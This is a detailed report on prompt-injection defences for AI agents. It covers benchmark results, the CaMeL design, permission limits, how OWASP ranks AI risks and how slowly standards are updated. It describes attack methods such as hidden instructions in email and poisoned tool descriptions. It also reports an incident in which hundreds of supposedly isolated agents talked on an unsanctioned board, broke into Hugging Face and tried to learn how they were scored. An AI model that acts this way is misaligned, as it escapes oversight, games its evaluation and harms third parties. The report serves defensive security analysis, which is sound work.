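| Known attacks, all scenarios | 1 | 0.1% |
| Known attacks, all scenarios | 10 | 0.7% |
| Known attacks, all scenarios | 15 | 1.0% |
| Known attacks, coding only | 15 | 0.3% |
| Adaptive attacker, coding, no probes | 200 | 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Adaptive attacker, coding, with probes | 200 | 18 of 40 scenarios |

On coding tasks, the same model resisted almost all attacks in one test but failed in more than three-quarters of the scenarios in the adaptive test. That test was deliberately hard. Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and a real attacker who tried 200 times might well be noticed. The probes helped, but attacks still succeeded in nearly half of the scenarios.

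The two tests also rank models differently. Claude Opus 5 did worse than Fable 5.1 on the known attacks, which succeeded against it 4.8% of the time within 15 attempts. It did better against Shade, which succeeded on 2.68% of attempts without probes, compared with 9.26% for Fable 5.1. A buyer who chose between them by one score could pick the model that is weaker against the attack that matters. Other developers' models did worse on the known attacks. Within 15 attempts, the attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best of these models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

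A fixed test also gets out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5 an attack success rate of 2.0% with 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. The rate in the later system card is 4.8%, most likely because Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks by then. Coding results have shifted too. VentureBeat reports that, according to the February 2026 system card, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In the same card, when the model controlled a computer screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards.

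Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the newest card for the Opus line, reports that the model does about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. But it refused openly malicious requests less often than the other models compared, so progress on injection does not guarantee progress on the rest of agent safety.

OpenAI publishes its results in a different form. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the model's robustness, as reported by OpenAI, as 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The second figure corresponds to a failure rate of almost 3%, but comparing it with Anthropic's would require knowing how many attempts the attacker had. VentureBeat found that OpenAI had tested the earlier GPT-5.5 only with attacks OpenAI already knew, and only through the connectors that link the model to other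 services.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that its latest models had "saturated" the commonly used tests, meaning they scored too well for the tests to reveal much. OpenAI therefore trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, against models that were learning to defend themselves. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of attack scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026). In 2025, humans had done better than automated search on a subset of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, where the humans together succeeded every time and the automated search 69% of the time. A rule requiring "testing by human experts" would therefore have made sense in 2025, but it might already require the less effective kind of attacker.

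There is less public evidence on Google's newest models. PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks, tests models on long office tasks. Its *FrontierBreach* describes itself as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model is hard to attack with existing tests but not immune.

Averages over many models are much worse than the best results. In *INFUSE* (2026), a language model judged 19.6% of attacked runs to be compromised, and fixed checks put the figure at 15.4%. Attack success rates have fallen steeply for the best models when the attacker has one to fifteen tries with known messages, but they remain high for many models when an adaptive attacker has 64 or 200 tries.

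### Why SQL injection was easier to fix

In an SQL injection, a visitor to a website types a command in SQL, a database language, into a box meant for something like a name. If the program pastes that text into its own command, the database runs both.

A parameterised query prevents this because the database receives the command with a placeholder for the name, and parses the command before filling in the name.

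A language model predicts what comes next in one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), so it has no such blank. A developer can put markers around the newsletter and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. But the markers are also tokens, and training only makes the model less likely to follow those instructions.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He compares them to a *confused deputy*, a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can fix ordinary software so that the trick stops working, but he doubts that they can do the same for a language model. He expects prompt injection to remain a risk that organisations have to manage, and advises them to be wary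 of products that claim to stop it.

SQL injection also shows how long even a fixable problem can last. Attacks began in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults have since made the flaw rare. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their software before designing it to withstand injection.

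The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 "may have solved" prompt injection for agents that browse the web, because no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. Browsing agents had been among the easiest to hijack. Months earlier, according to VentureBeat, attacks on the browser agent built on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. Companies do not need a mathematical guarantee for every use, and a small remaining risk may be acceptable for an assistant that only looks up train times.

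But zero successes in 129 scenarios doesn't rule out a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations. Results also depend on which attacks are used. For the browser tests in its later card, Anthropic generated the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, then replayed them against newer ones. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP still called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

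### Restricting what the agent can do

None of the twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* limits an agent's permissions. The case for least privilege rests mostly on how software works, since an assistant cannot use a sending tool it does not have, however an attacker words the hidden paragraph. No known experiment has tested the same assistant under adaptive attack with and without such a tool, so it is hard to say how much harm the restriction prevents overall.

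Removing an agent's tools would not prevent all harm, because it does nothing to stop attacks that only change the agent's answer, for example by making a summary leave out an urgent message. *BrowseSafe++* separated these attacks from those that had to change something in an application. Against Sonnet 5, the adaptive attacker succeeded on 40.57% of the first kind and 7.90% of the second.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* comes closest to a controlled comparison. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while a filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging, but the attackers typed directly to the model and tried to extract protected information. A filter can look for a known password, though it would have more trouble recognising the contents of a merger file that the model had summarised or translated.

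The best-known design that restricts an agent from the outside is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Its central idea is that the model which decides what to do should never read the untrusted text. Applied to the email assistant, it would work as follows:

1. The employee asks for a summary of the new mail and replies to routine questions. A *privileged* model reads only this request and writes a short program for it: fetch the messages, summarise each one, draft a reply and send it to the person who wrote.
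2. A separate piece of ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program line by line.
3. When a step requires reading a message, the interpreter passes the text to a *quarantined* model. This model has no tools. It can only return the item it was asked for, such as a summary or a date.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to every piece of data, recording where it came from and who may see it. Anything derived from that data carries the label with it.
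5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against rules written in code. If the program is about to send material from a confidential file to an outside address, the interpreter blocks the action or asks the employee to confirm it.

The hidden paragraph reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot add a file search to the program. If the program already includes a search, because some routine questions need one, the labels still keep confidential material from reaching the stranger. The design guarantees that untrusted text cannot change which steps the program takes and that data cannot flow where the rules forbid. This holds even if the hidden paragraph completely controls the quarantined model's output, so rewording the paragraph does not help an attacker.

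CaMeL's guarantee depends on the rules it is given. If the company forgets to mark the merger folder as confidential, the interpreter will let the folder's contents out. CaMeL also does not ensure that a summary is accurate, because the quarantined model still writes it.

CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Open-ended requests cause the most difficulty. If the employee says "do whatever the client asks in this email", the privileged model cannot plan the steps without access to the email's contents.

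CaMeL has not undergone the test that defeated the twelve other defences. Five of the researchers who ran that test had helped design CaMeL, so an attack by an independent team would be especially useful. Such a team would have to find an error in the interpreter or a gap in the rules. Programmers can repair either of these, but nobody knows how to repair a language model's susceptibility to persuasive wording in the same way.

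### Human approval

Human approval has much weaker experimental support. No known controlled trial has measured how often people catch an injected action when an agent asks them to confirm it. The competition that required concealment is indirect evidence that it matters what people see when they are asked to approve. An employee who sees only the assistant's final summary has little chance of noticing a well-hidden attack. The full record of the agent's actions would reveal it, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such records too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

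An approval request that names the file and the address just before the action is more promising, though people may still approve it out of the fatigue that Nguyen and colleagues described. In its coding tool, Anthropic has moved part of this judgement to a classifier that blocks dangerous-looking tool calls by default. Classifiers aren't subject to fatigue, but adaptive attackers have fooled them before.

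### What a rule could require

Suppose a regulator required companies to follow the lists' advice by filtering incoming text, marking untrusted material and using a model trained to resist injection. The company with the email assistant could comply, pass its audit and still lose the merger files. The measures would still help, because they stop careless attackers and make skilled ones work harder. But the experiments do not support treating them as proof that the assistant is safe.

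A rule could instead set a maximum attack success rate. The regulator would then have to specify the number of attempts, whether the attacker adapts, how capable the attacker is and who provides the attacker. With a limit of 1%, Claude Fable 5.1 would pass on known attacks with up to 15 attempts but fail against Shade, even with the probes switched on. A real company would notice repeated attempts, which is some reason to limit them in the test. But some attacks work on many models, so an attacker can practise on his own copy of a similar assistant and then send the company a single email. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks succeeded on all seven models in 284 of the 1,024 tasks.

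Limits on permissions are easier to justify as requirements because they do not depend on predicting the attacker's words. David C quotes a principle from a discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An email assistant should therefore not be able to open the company's files while it reads a stranger's message.

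The company would lose some convenience, since the assistant could no longer look up an answer in the files and send it to an outside customer by itself. A regulator would have to decide whether to allow exceptions, perhaps with a CaMeL-style check or a person's approval. For the hardest cases, David C advises that a language model may not be suitable if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

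## What incident records show about the rankings

Attack experiments show what a determined attacker can do to an AI system, but not how often such attacks happen outside a laboratory. For the 2026 LLM Top 10, OWASP's volunteers compared their vote with incident records for the first time. Prompt injection, which heads the list, would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone.

### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

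The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, programs that sort each record by type of risk. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that 6,639 of the records had enough detail to sort. That left out 1,075, or about 14%.

The vote counts for 75% of each entry's standing and the incident data for 25%. The project's leaders explained that the list is a consensus product, and that one noisy year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They considered 25% enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the data were far apart. These are good reasons to give the data less weight than the vote, but they would support 15% or 35% about as well.

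The word "incident" also covers two things here. Vulnerability databases list flaws found in software, whether or not anyone has exploited them, while harm databases collect cases in which someone was harmed. A researcher who reports a hole in a popular chatbot plug-in may therefore add a record to a vulnerability database even if nobody was harmed. The company with the email assistant might lose its merger files without adding a record there, because vulnerability databases mostly cover products that other people use, and the company built its assistant for its own staff.

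Other collections differ widely in size. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index that maps every entry to both OWASP lists, has more than 7,000 entries, rated from critical down to informational. *The Agent Incident Registry* placed 451 records within the scope of the Agentic Top 10. Much of that difference must come from what the compilers chose to count.

### Why the records contain so few prompt injections

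OWASP attributes the low count to good defence, which its volunteers call a "defense effect", according to Invicti. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP as saying, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". The reasoning is sound in principle, because a threat can be serious and still cause few recorded incidents if teams defend against it well.

But OWASP credits this effect to mature security teams, which many companies don't have. If defence were the whole explanation, those companies' assistants should still be producing plenty of incidents. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers' injection techniques are improving faster than detection by models is improving. If so, more attacks should be getting through, as they did when researchers used adaptive attackers in the laboratory.

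Under-reporting could explain the gap even if no defence has worked. A company that finds an injection in its own assistant can fix it quietly, and has good reason to. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* (Cross, 2026) cites a survey of 501 American IT and security professionals by the security vendor IRONSCALES, which found that most enterprises deploying AI agents had already had a security incident involving one. If that is even roughly right, the public databases contain a small fraction of what happens. But a vendor's survey may use "incident" loosely, and the finding doesn't show how many incidents began with an injection.

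The classifiers may also have filed injections under other headings. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes for Taiwanese developers OWASP's diagram of the ten risks, which arranges them in three rings. Attacks enter through the outer ring, become more serious in the middle ring and cause their final harm in the centre. The theft of the merger files would cross all three, entering as a prompt injection, reaching the outside world through excessive agency and ending as a disclosure of sensitive information. The first people to write about a breach often know what leaked before they know how. If the only public record reads "AI assistant leaked confidential files", a classifier will reasonably file it under disclosure.

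This reading fits the pattern quite well. Disclosure and excessive agency were both prominent in the incident data, and either could be the later stage of an attack that began with an injection. OWASP also acknowledges in its guidance that the risks increasingly overlap, according to SC Media.

OWASP's voters may overestimate the danger of prompt injection. It is the best-known flaw of language models and is easy to demonstrate on stage, and some of the people who rank it also sell protection against it. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, points out that Wilson is chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company, and advises reading his views with both roles in mind. Real attackers may have little use for injection while stolen passwords still work. But many of the voters attack AI systems for a living, and the experiments show that they are right about what is possible.

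Better data could separate these explanations. Researchers could collect full logs from the AI assistants of a random sample of companies. They could also reread a sample of OWASP's 6,639 records and note separately how each incident began and how it ended.

| Explanation | What the researchers would find if it were right |
|---|---|
| Heavy defence | Many attempts but few successes, with more successes at poorly defended companies |
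| Under-reporting | Many successful injections that never reached a public database |
| Misclassification | Many records filed under leaks or excessive agency that began with an injection |
| Overestimated risk | Few serious attempts, and few successes even at poorly defended companies |

More than one of these explanations could be right. Misclassification would be the easiest to check, because doing so requires only a few hundred existing records and two careful readers working independently.

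Compulsory reporting would help with the second explanation, but Europe's newest scheme covers only part of the problem. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn national authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. Constantin notes that the Act governs products, not how a company deploys an agent. The maker of a mail program would have to report an exploited flaw in it, but this rule would not require a report from the company that gave its assistant access to both a stranger's email and the merger files, because that was a deployment choice.

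The low count could also matter in court. The US Federal Trade Commission used OWASP's web list against D-Link. If a regulator similarly cited the ranking as evidence that prompt injection is widespread, the defendant could respond that OWASP's own figures do not support that claim.

### Misinformation, the opposite case

OWASP defines "misinformation" as false or unsupported output believable enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's action. Voters ranked it near the bottom even though it was near the top in the incident data, a gap Invicti calls the widest in the list. It finished seventh, two places higher than in the previous edition.

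An AI model's mistakes can cause harm without an attacker. Suppose a customer asks the email assistant whether her contract includes a renewal discount. The assistant invents one and confidently confirms it, and the company must now honour the discount or argue about it. Invicti imagines a coding assistant that reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, wasting three hours of an engineer's time. The volunteers worry that such mistakes now go straight into other software and cause it to take the wrong actions.

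The software security vendor Mend.io suggests that practitioners ranked misinformation low because they are used to thinking about attackers. That seems plausible, and it is a weakness in a list that security specialists choose by ballot. Mend.io also reads the records as evidence that the most expensive failures have no attacker. A count of incidents cannot support that claim, because it gives a small loss the same weight as a large one.

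The incident data could exaggerate misinformation and understate injection because a chatbot's false answer is easier to see than a well-hidden injection. Someone who receives a false answer can post it online the same day. A database of AI harms will therefore collect many such cases, and fewer of the well-hidden injections that leave victims with nothing to post.

The votes and incident records agreed most closely on two other entries. Invicti says they fully agree only on sensitive information disclosure. Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, said in OWASP's press release that they agree most clearly on excessive agency. A regulator can be only somewhat more confident about these two entries than about injection or misinformation, because the two measures are not independent. Voters follow the same news that fills a harm database.

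### How the weighting affects the order

The order depends both on the weights and on how the volunteers turned votes and incidents into scores. They can't simply have taken a weighted average of each entry's two ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best on incidents, so its weighted average rank would be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11, or 3.5. If sensitive information disclosure was second on both measures, its average would be 2, and it would have taken first place. Injection must have led the vote by a wide margin on a finer scale than rank, or the volunteers must have allowed for the defence effect.

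Invented scores illustrate how much the choice of weights can matter. Suppose each entry can receive up to ten points from the vote and another ten from the incident data. Prompt injection gets 10 from the vote and 1 from the incidents, while misinformation gets 3 and 9.

| Weight of the incident data | Prompt injection | Misinformation | Higher entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.00 | 3.00 | Prompt injection |
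| 25% | 7.75 | 4.50 | Prompt injection |
| 50% | 5.50 | 6.00 | Misinformation |
| 100% | 1.00 | 9.00 | Misinformation |

With these scores, the two entries change places when the incident data are weighted at just under 47%, even though neither risk has changed. If a rule let companies start with the top five entries, the volunteers' choice of weights could therefore move a company's budget from one problem to the other.

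### Three cases from 2026

New incidents are a useful test of the categories because the volunteers could not have designed the categories to fit them. Each of the three cases below fits at least one category, but each also involves something important that the lists don't cover.

OWASP's round-up of exploits from the first quarter of 2026 includes a breach of Mexican government systems by an attacker who had help from a commercial AI model. OWASP mapped the breach to excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure in the LLM list and to tool misuse in the agentic list, according to Claw Times. Those headings make some sense for the AI company, whose product did things it should not have done. They are much less useful to the government bodies, which lost data from their own computers and would have been just as exposed if they had never installed a language model. The lists are meant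 for people who build AI applications and give little help to an organisation attacked by someone using one.

OWASP is aware of that danger. In spring 2026 it joined the SANS Institute and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in an emergency briefing. They warned that AI tools can now produce working exploits faster than organisations can install patches. But a company that audits itself against either top ten would not come across this warning.

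In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the evaluation. Cross lists the break-in under supply chain risk and describes how the agents found and shared a zero-day exploit, a way to attack a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

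The label "supply chain risk" fits the possible consequences but not the cause. Many companies download models from Hugging Face, so a tampered one could have spread widely. The heading closest to the cause is "Rogue agents", tenth in the Agentic Top 10. The remedies for insecure communication between agents would not have helped, because the agents wrote the messages themselves.

Neither list has an entry for hundreds of agents working together towards a goal that nobody gave them. The lists also don't cover attacks on an organisation that isn't running the agents, as happened to Hugging Face. It could have followed every recommendation for its own AI applications and still have been attacked.

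The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea for the third case, the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. Futurism's account of Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Which checklist entry applies depends on how the attackers took over the tool. If they used hostile text, the entry would be prompt injection, or goal hijack in the agentic list. If they tampered with a component, it would be a supply chain attack, and if they used a stolen login, it would be identity and privilege abuse. Excessive agency would also apply if the tool had more power than its work required.

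None of the headings covers the sham interviews, which are an old confidence trick. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the victim's AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. An auditor who examined only the tool would therefore have missed much of the attack.

### What incident counts leave out

Incident counts don't show how likely each kind of incident is, because nobody knows how many systems were exposed to each risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a database holds 200 cases of misinformation from a million chatbots and 50 cases of excessive agency from 10,000 agents. Misinformation has four times as many records, but an agent is 25 times as likely as a chatbot to be in the database (0.5% compared with 0.02%). A government that wants to reduce the total number of incidents might start with the chatbots, while a company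 deciding whether to install an agent needs to compare the rates.

The same problem affects the rise of excessive agency to third place. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat programs when the list began, but that agents with memory and access to tools had become the norm by 2026. More agents will produce more incidents even if each agent is as safe as before or somewhat safer.

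What counts as one incident is also unclear. The break-in at Hugging Face could be one record or 700, depending on whether the compiler counts attacks or attackers.

Incident databases omit attacks that nobody notices. After the theft of the merger files, the employee would see a normal summary, and the logs would contain a permitted search and a message sent from a valid account. Cross reports that Obsidian Security, another vendor, found that traditional security tools routinely miss agents gaining privileges they shouldn't have. The most skilful attacks are the least likely to leave a record, so an incident database will tend to make careful attackers look rarer than they are.

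Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that excessive agency deserves its high rank. He argues that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own weaknesses, so restricting it could leave an organisation less secure. Researchers can't test this claim with incident databases, which list the damage that agents have done but not the breaches they have stopped. They would need to compare breaches at similar organisations, some with tightly restricted agents and some without.

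## How quickly the lists and the rules that cite them are updated

Between 2023 and 2026, AI agents with memory and access to tools went from rare to common. A company that relies on a checklist needs the volunteers who write it to notice such a change promptly. If a rule cites the checklist, the company also needs a regulator to notice that the volunteers have revised it. Edition histories give a rough measure of how long each takes.

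### The edition dates

| Document | Publication dates | Time between editions |
|---|---|---|
| Web Top 10 | 2003, 2004, 2007, 2010, 2013, 2017, 2021, 2025 | 1, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 years |
| LLM Top 10 | 1 August 2023, 17 November 2024, 3 August 2026 | 474 days, then 624 days |
| Documents on AI agents | February 2025 (threat catalogue), December 2025 (Agentic Top 10) | About ten months |
| Machine Learning Security Top 10 | Draft only | No finished edition |

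The software company Kapernikov gives the years of the web editions up to 2021, and ThaiCERT's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Highlights Supply Chain Risks and Misconfiguration of Systems* (2025) reported the eighth edition in November 2025. OWASP itself gives the dates of the LLM lists, the first in OWASP (2023), the second in OWASP (2024) and the third on its download page.

OWASP's volunteers used to revise the web list every three years and now take four. In March 2025 OWASP promised on its website to release the new edition in the first half of that year, according to Splunk's *The OWASP Top 10 Explained* (2025). It announced the edition in November, more than four months late.

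CPO Magazine attributes the irregular schedule mainly to the continual development of testing methods. For the 2025 edition, more than a dozen security firms and some anonymous donors gave OWASP data on over 2.8 million applications. A new kind of flaw can appear in such data only after someone has worked out how to test for it and the firms have run the test on many customers' software. Good evidence about web flaws therefore arrives late, which delays any list that waits for it.

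The volunteers who wrote the LLM Top 10 in 2023 had no such data to wait for. Steve Wilson collected research papers, summarised them with ChatGPT, showed it some entries from the web list and asked it for a draft in the same format, as he recounts in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book. The volunteers then gave themselves eight weeks to finish a first version, according to ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk*. They had version 0.5 ready five weeks after announcing the project, OWASP (2023) reported. In October they published a minor update, version 1.1, which dealt with 35 suggestions from readers, according to OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023).

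Updates have since slowed. The second gap between editions was 150 days, or about a third, longer than the first. Two gaps are too few to establish a trend, and extra work may explain the difference. For the 2026 edition, the volunteers sorted thousands of incident records for the first time, and between editions the wider project wrote a series of documents on agents.

A longer gap between editions also does not mean the old one had become more outdated. The 2025 edition added entries on system prompt leaks and on flaws in the search that finds documents for a model. The 2026 edition kept all ten categories, renamed one and changed the rank of eight. A company still using the 2025 list in July 2026 had nearly the right headings, but its list ranked excessive agency sixth and gave older advice about prompt injection.

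The web list has had worse lapses. "Security misconfiguration", which covers mistakes like leaving a default page or an unnecessary port open, was tenth on the first list. OWASP removed it in 2007, brought it back in 2010 and ranked it second by 2025, according to NVISO. A rule tied to the 2007 edition would have omitted the subject for at least three years, although badly configured servers were probably still a risk.

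Such gaps are less likely now because the categories have become broader. NVISO counts twelve additions and seven removals over the list's history, with no removals since 2017. OWASP has made room for new entries by merging older ones. Server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker chooses, had its own entry in 2021, but OWASP merged it into "Broken access control" in 2025. Broad categories go out of date slowly because most new attacks fit under them, but they give testers less idea of what to look for. The LLM list may be getting broader too, since its "hidden context exposure" entry covers more than the entry on leaked system prompts that it replaced.

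The Machine Learning Security Top 10 has never been finished. OWASP marked one copy in circulation "Draft release v0.3", and its own page still carried a draft notice in July 2026. The notice does not show whether anyone is still working on the list. The UK's implementation guide lists the draft among its references. This does little harm in voluntary guidance, but a regulator who made the list compulsory would have to specify the draft number, and companies would have to hope that OWASP did not revise it.

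### From tool poisoning to official guidance

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools. In its *MCP Security Notification* of 1 April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs described an attack on MCP that it calls *tool poisoning*. Each tool comes with a description that the model reads to learn what the tool does, and an attacker who controls the tool can put instructions there.

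Suppose the company with the email assistant adds a calendar tool from an outside supplier. The employee sees a tool called "Calendar", while the model receives a longer text that includes an instruction to attach the latest merger file to every meeting invitation. An attacker doesn't need to send the employee a hostile newsletter, because the hostile text came with the tool. Invariant Labs named Anthropic, OpenAI and the coding tool Cursor among the providers whose products were susceptible to this kind of attack.

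Eight months later, OWASP published the Agentic Top 10, whose entry on the agentic supply chain covers poisoned tools. Meanwhile, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) was preparing its guidance on agents. A summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*, gives the dates of the consultation and the final text.

| Date | Event | Days since the attack was described |
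|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2025 | Invariant Labs describes tool poisoning | 0 |
| 22 October 2025 | CSA publishes a draft for comment | 204 |
| 10 December 2025 | OWASP publishes the Agentic Top 10 | 253 |
| 31 December 2025 | CSA's consultation closes | 274 |
| 17 June 2026 | CSA publishes the final text | 442 |

The volunteers' and the regulator's delays overlapped because CSA released its draft seven weeks before OWASP published the Agentic Top 10. The total therefore can't be divided into 253 days for the volunteers and 189 for the regulator. CSA took 238 days to go from draft to final text, including 70 days for public comment. If it had started only when the Agentic Top 10 appeared and worked at the same speed, it would have finished in August 2026.

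The figure of 253 days also overstates how long readers went without a warning. Tool poisoning is a form of indirect prompt injection, and the LLM Top 10 of November 2024 already covered both prompt injection and tampered components. OWASP's catalogue of threats to agents had been out since February, and Invariant Labs published countermeasures along with the attack. A company whose engineers read security news could have acted in the first week of April instead of waiting until December for an entry about agents and their tools.

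The volunteers worked faster on some other attacks. OWASP's presentation of the Agentic Top 10 illustrates goal hijacking with EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers disclosed in June 2025, and rogue agents with a July incident at the coding company Replit. Those examples were about five or six months old at the time. Companies can also start using the volunteers' work sooner than governments do. OWASP says that by December, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were referring to its February catalogue or building it into products.

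Regulators' speed depends heavily on what they produce. The US health department moved quickly because it only had to mention the LLM Top 10 in an advisory, but the list was still a draft. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote its own requirements and took longer, publishing its four controls for AI agents about nine months after the Agentic Top 10 and seventeen months after Invariant Labs' notice.

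### The timetable of a formal standard

Work on prEN 18282, the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act, began in 2024. The committee was due to send the draft out for public enquiry by 27 August 2025 but sent it on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026). National standards bodies then collected comments. Germany's, DIN, accepted them until 15 July and charged at least €149.80 for a copy of the draft (DIN, 2026). Publication is planned for 12 January 2027, so the committee has about six months after the German deadline to deal with comments from up to 34 countries.

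After the standard is published, the European Commission must still cite it before companies gain legal protection. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 applied most duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, five months before the planned publication. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties, partly because the standards were not ready. The duties would then apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest to systems such as those that rank job applicants, and by 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Even with the December 2027 date, a company that waited for the published standard would have less than eleven months to conform.

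OWASP's volunteers published two editions of the LLM Top 10 and the first Agentic Top 10 while the committee worked on one text. The comparison is a little unfair because the committee has to write requirements that a company's legal position may depend on, produce them in three official languages, and let national bodies object to them. The volunteers can publish a list of risks without settling how to test for each one.

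Slow drafting is most harmful when a standard names particular attacks. The committee took its five main headings from the AI Act, whose wording dates from 2024. But the standard also requires companies to look for threats to their own systems, and it lists events in a system's life that call for new tests. A company doing this properly in 2028 should find tool poisoning, and attacks nobody has described yet, without waiting for the committee to add a heading. The standard therefore depends less on when it was last revised, though it leaves more to the judgement of the company and whoever checks its work.

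### Auditing against a text that keeps changing

Volunteers revise OWASP's AI Exchange continuously instead of publishing editions, so a contributor could have added tool poisoning in the week Invariant Labs described it. For an engineer who wants current advice, the Exchange is a better choice than a list that may be twenty months old.

Continuous revision is less convenient for an auditor. Suppose she uses the Exchange to examine the email assistant in March and a competitor's assistant in June. In April an editor adds advice to show users the full description of every tool. The competitor fails on that point, while the first company passed in March without being checked for it. If the first company fails a second audit in September, its managers will want to know whether the cause is weaker security or advice added since the first audit.

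She could choose a fixed version of the text herself. OWASP offers the Exchange as a PDF and keeps it on GitHub, a site that records every change to a file and gives each saved version an identifier. If she puts the identifier in her report, another auditor can retrieve the same text. At the next audit, she can have GitHub show what has changed and concentrate on that. She would in effect be making her own dated edition, but without the final vote and edit that a Top 10 gets, so it might include a passage that an editor was halfway through rewriting.

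She could also send the assistant the same hostile messages each year and record whether any company file reached an outside address. The results would be comparable from year to year, whatever happened to the Exchange. But they would become less informative as developers trained their models on known attacks, so she would also need new attacks to measure the present danger.

OWASP advertises the "First and only AI security certification" on the Exchange's home page. Because the Exchange's text can change on any day, a certificate should give the date or version of the material it is based on.

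### Volunteers and the companies that employ them

Volunteers write these lists in addition to their jobs. Wilson expected ten or fifteen people to be interested in the first LLM list and soon had 260 in the expert group, according to ReversingLabs. More volunteers can improve a list but also delay it, because a much smaller number of people have to turn the suggestions into a consistent text. One person, Ads Dawson of the AI company Cohere, led the work on version 1.1. The Agentic Top 10 attracted thousands of comments, and somebody had to read each one.

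The people who know most about AI security, and whose employers are most willing to let them spend time on it, often work for companies that sell it. Wilson, then at Contrast Security, asked Jeff Williams, a founder of both OWASP and Contrast, for his opinion on the first draft.

Six years earlier, an entry that Contrast had suggested for the web list caused a dispute. The project's leaders included the entry, called "Insufficient attack protection", in a draft of the new Top 10 published in April 2017. Under this entry, an application was deficient if it could not detect and block attacks while running. Contrast sold software that did this. Critics complained that the absence of a product is not a vulnerability, and that a company could tell customers they needed its product to comply with the OWASP Top 10.

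The proposal had some merit, since many applications cannot detect attacks, but OWASP backed down. New leaders took over the project, asked for more data and surveyed over 500 practitioners. They filled eight places from the data and two from the survey, and published the final list in November without the disputed entry. In tenth place they put "Insufficient logging and monitoring", which covers part of the same problem but can be fixed without buying anything from Contrast. Releasing a public draft had kept the disputed entry off the final list, but it delayed the list by about seven months.

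In an open letter in February 2023, leaders of several prominent OWASP projects told the foundation that it had not kept up with their needs. They wanted better governance and, above all, enough funding to pay people for work that volunteers could no longer manage in their spare time. Some of them remained dissatisfied with OWASP's response, and that August the team behind ZAP, a widely used tool for testing websites, moved the project to the Linux Foundation.

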